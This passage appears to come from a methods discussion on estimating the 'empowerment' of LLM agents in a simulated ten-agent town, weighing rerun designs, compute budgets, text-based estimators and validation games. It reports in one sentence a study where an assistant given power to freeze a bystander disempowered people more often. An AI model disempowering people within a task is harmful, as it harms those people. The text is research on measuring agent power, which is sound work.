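| Screen every agent and checkpoint, then measure a tenth in full | 8,000 | 2.4 million | Misses power that the screening actions don't reveal |
| Randomise all agents' first actions at once | 4,000 | 1.2 million | The others begin by acting at random |
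| Restart without forcing anything | 4,000 | 1.2 million | Measures only effective empowerment |

In the screening design, the researcher tries two very different actions for each of the 200 combinations of agent and checkpoint, with ten continuations per action, which takes 4,000 runs. She then applies the full procedure to the twenty combinations with the largest differences, which takes another 4,000. She must use only the new runs for the final figures, because the differences that were largest in the screening were partly due to luck.

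The two designs that need the least computation use each run for all ten agents. In the first, the researcher restarts the simulation from each checkpoint 200 times and draws a random first action for every agent. The other agents' first actions then act as noise when measuring any one agent's empowerment. If B always leaves its switch up, A has 1 bit of empowerment, but this design gives A 0 bits because it also randomises B's switch.

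In the other, she restarts each checkpoint 200 times and lets everyone act freely. The agents' first actions still vary from run to run, because language models choose words partly at random. Since the goals and memories are the same in every restart, they can't produce a false link between an agent's action and the outcome. This makes the design more reliable than the original log, but some problems remain:

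- An agent that always does the same thing gets 0 bits.
- If agents act in turn, an agent's action may depend on a random move just before it, which can affect the outcome too.
- If an agent stores the reasoning behind its action, this reasoning may guide its later behaviour, so the estimate can't separate the effect of the action from that of the reasoning.

Another option is to reduce the computation each run needs. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) simulates the evacuation of 12,278 people at a university ceremony, fast enough for emergency planners to change an announcement and compare the results. It handles movement, fire and crowding with an ordinary program, and calls a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, only when an agent's situation changes. If the same rule removed two-thirds of the calls in the town, the full design would need 4 million. But *WhatIf* also gives each agent a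 short context instead of a long-term memory. Such agents may forget what the trader told them, so the researcher would be measuring the trader's power in a different society.

She can also choose the checkpoints more carefully. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) predicts which events in a log matter without rerunning anything, though in some kinds of log, picking well-connected events works just as well. Rerunning is more accurate when the budget is large enough. The paper's method defines an event's importance by the effect of removing it, so it would need recalibrating to find moments when a different action changes the outcome. It also assumes that replays are deterministic.

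An estimator that learns from text, such as EELMA, could pool data from similar checkpoints. In single-agent tests by Song and colleagues, EELMA's estimates settled after about half of the recorded runs, or roughly 400 to 800 runs for the two text games. Nobody has shown that this holds for ten agents, and the researcher would have to accept EELMA's known errors on paraphrased text.

### Checking the result

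Before she trusts a figure for the town, the researcher should test the whole procedure on small text games for which she can calculate the right answer. The switch example is a good start, because A's empowerment follows from B's rule. If B leaves its switch up 80 per cent of the time and A can't see the setting, for instance, A's empowerment is 0.28 bits.

In the first round of tests, ordinary programs should play B, so that the rule is certain. A program can describe the switches and rooms in varied language and give A's goal to B in private. If the procedure gives 1 bit where B already knows A's goal, it has not removed the error caused by hidden goals. The tests take little compute, but 40 continuations per action are too few for the 0.28-bit case, where the standard error is about 0.09 bits. With 400 per action, the standard error falls to about 0.03 bits.

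Language models can then take over B's role with the same rules in their prompts. They may not follow the rules exactly, so the researcher should sample B's responses to each position of A's switch and recalculate the correct value. A failure at this stage is more likely to come from the restarts or from how the procedure reads the text.

Other games can test the remaining obstacles. To test influence through language, A could send a message to C, who passes it to B, who sets the switch two rounds later. A's control over the room should be 0 bits until B acts and 1 bit afterwards. For a game with more outcomes, she can use Borah's common pool and compare the estimates with the earlier values of 2.58 bits for the boss and 4.17 for the king. The pool follows fixed rules, so she needs only one run for each allowed withdrawal, 37 in all.

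The correct empowerment values for the town are unknown, but the researcher can test an estimate by changing the town in ways whose effects she can predict. The simplest test is to remove one of the trader's permissions. If the trader loses the right to vote, its empowerment over the sales tax should fall, unless it can persuade others to vote as it wishes. If it never voted anyway, its effective empowerment should stay about the same. An estimate that doesn't distinguish these cases isn't measuring the intended quantity.

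Yang and colleagues found that giving the assistant the power to freeze the bystander greatly increased the disempowerment rate under one objective but not under the other. A measure based on what agents do may therefore stay the same when their permissions change. To test for power that an agent doesn't use, the researcher has to force the agent to use the permission.

She also needs changes that should make no difference. She can rename the trader, rephrase the rules, or restart twice with the same action and compare the two sets of outcomes. In the random-step test by Canale and Soulis, comparing two restarts with the same action gave a difference of −0.6 percentage points, close to the expected zero. The login study by Song and colleagues could use a similar control where valid credentials open an empty panel. If typing the credentials still scored highly, the score would not depend on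 the access they give.

Taking away a permission also changes the trader's prompt, which alone may change how a language model behaves. To check for this, the researcher can remove a tool that does nothing and repeat the measurement. If the estimate falls as much as it did when the trader lost its vote, losing the vote did not cause the original drop.
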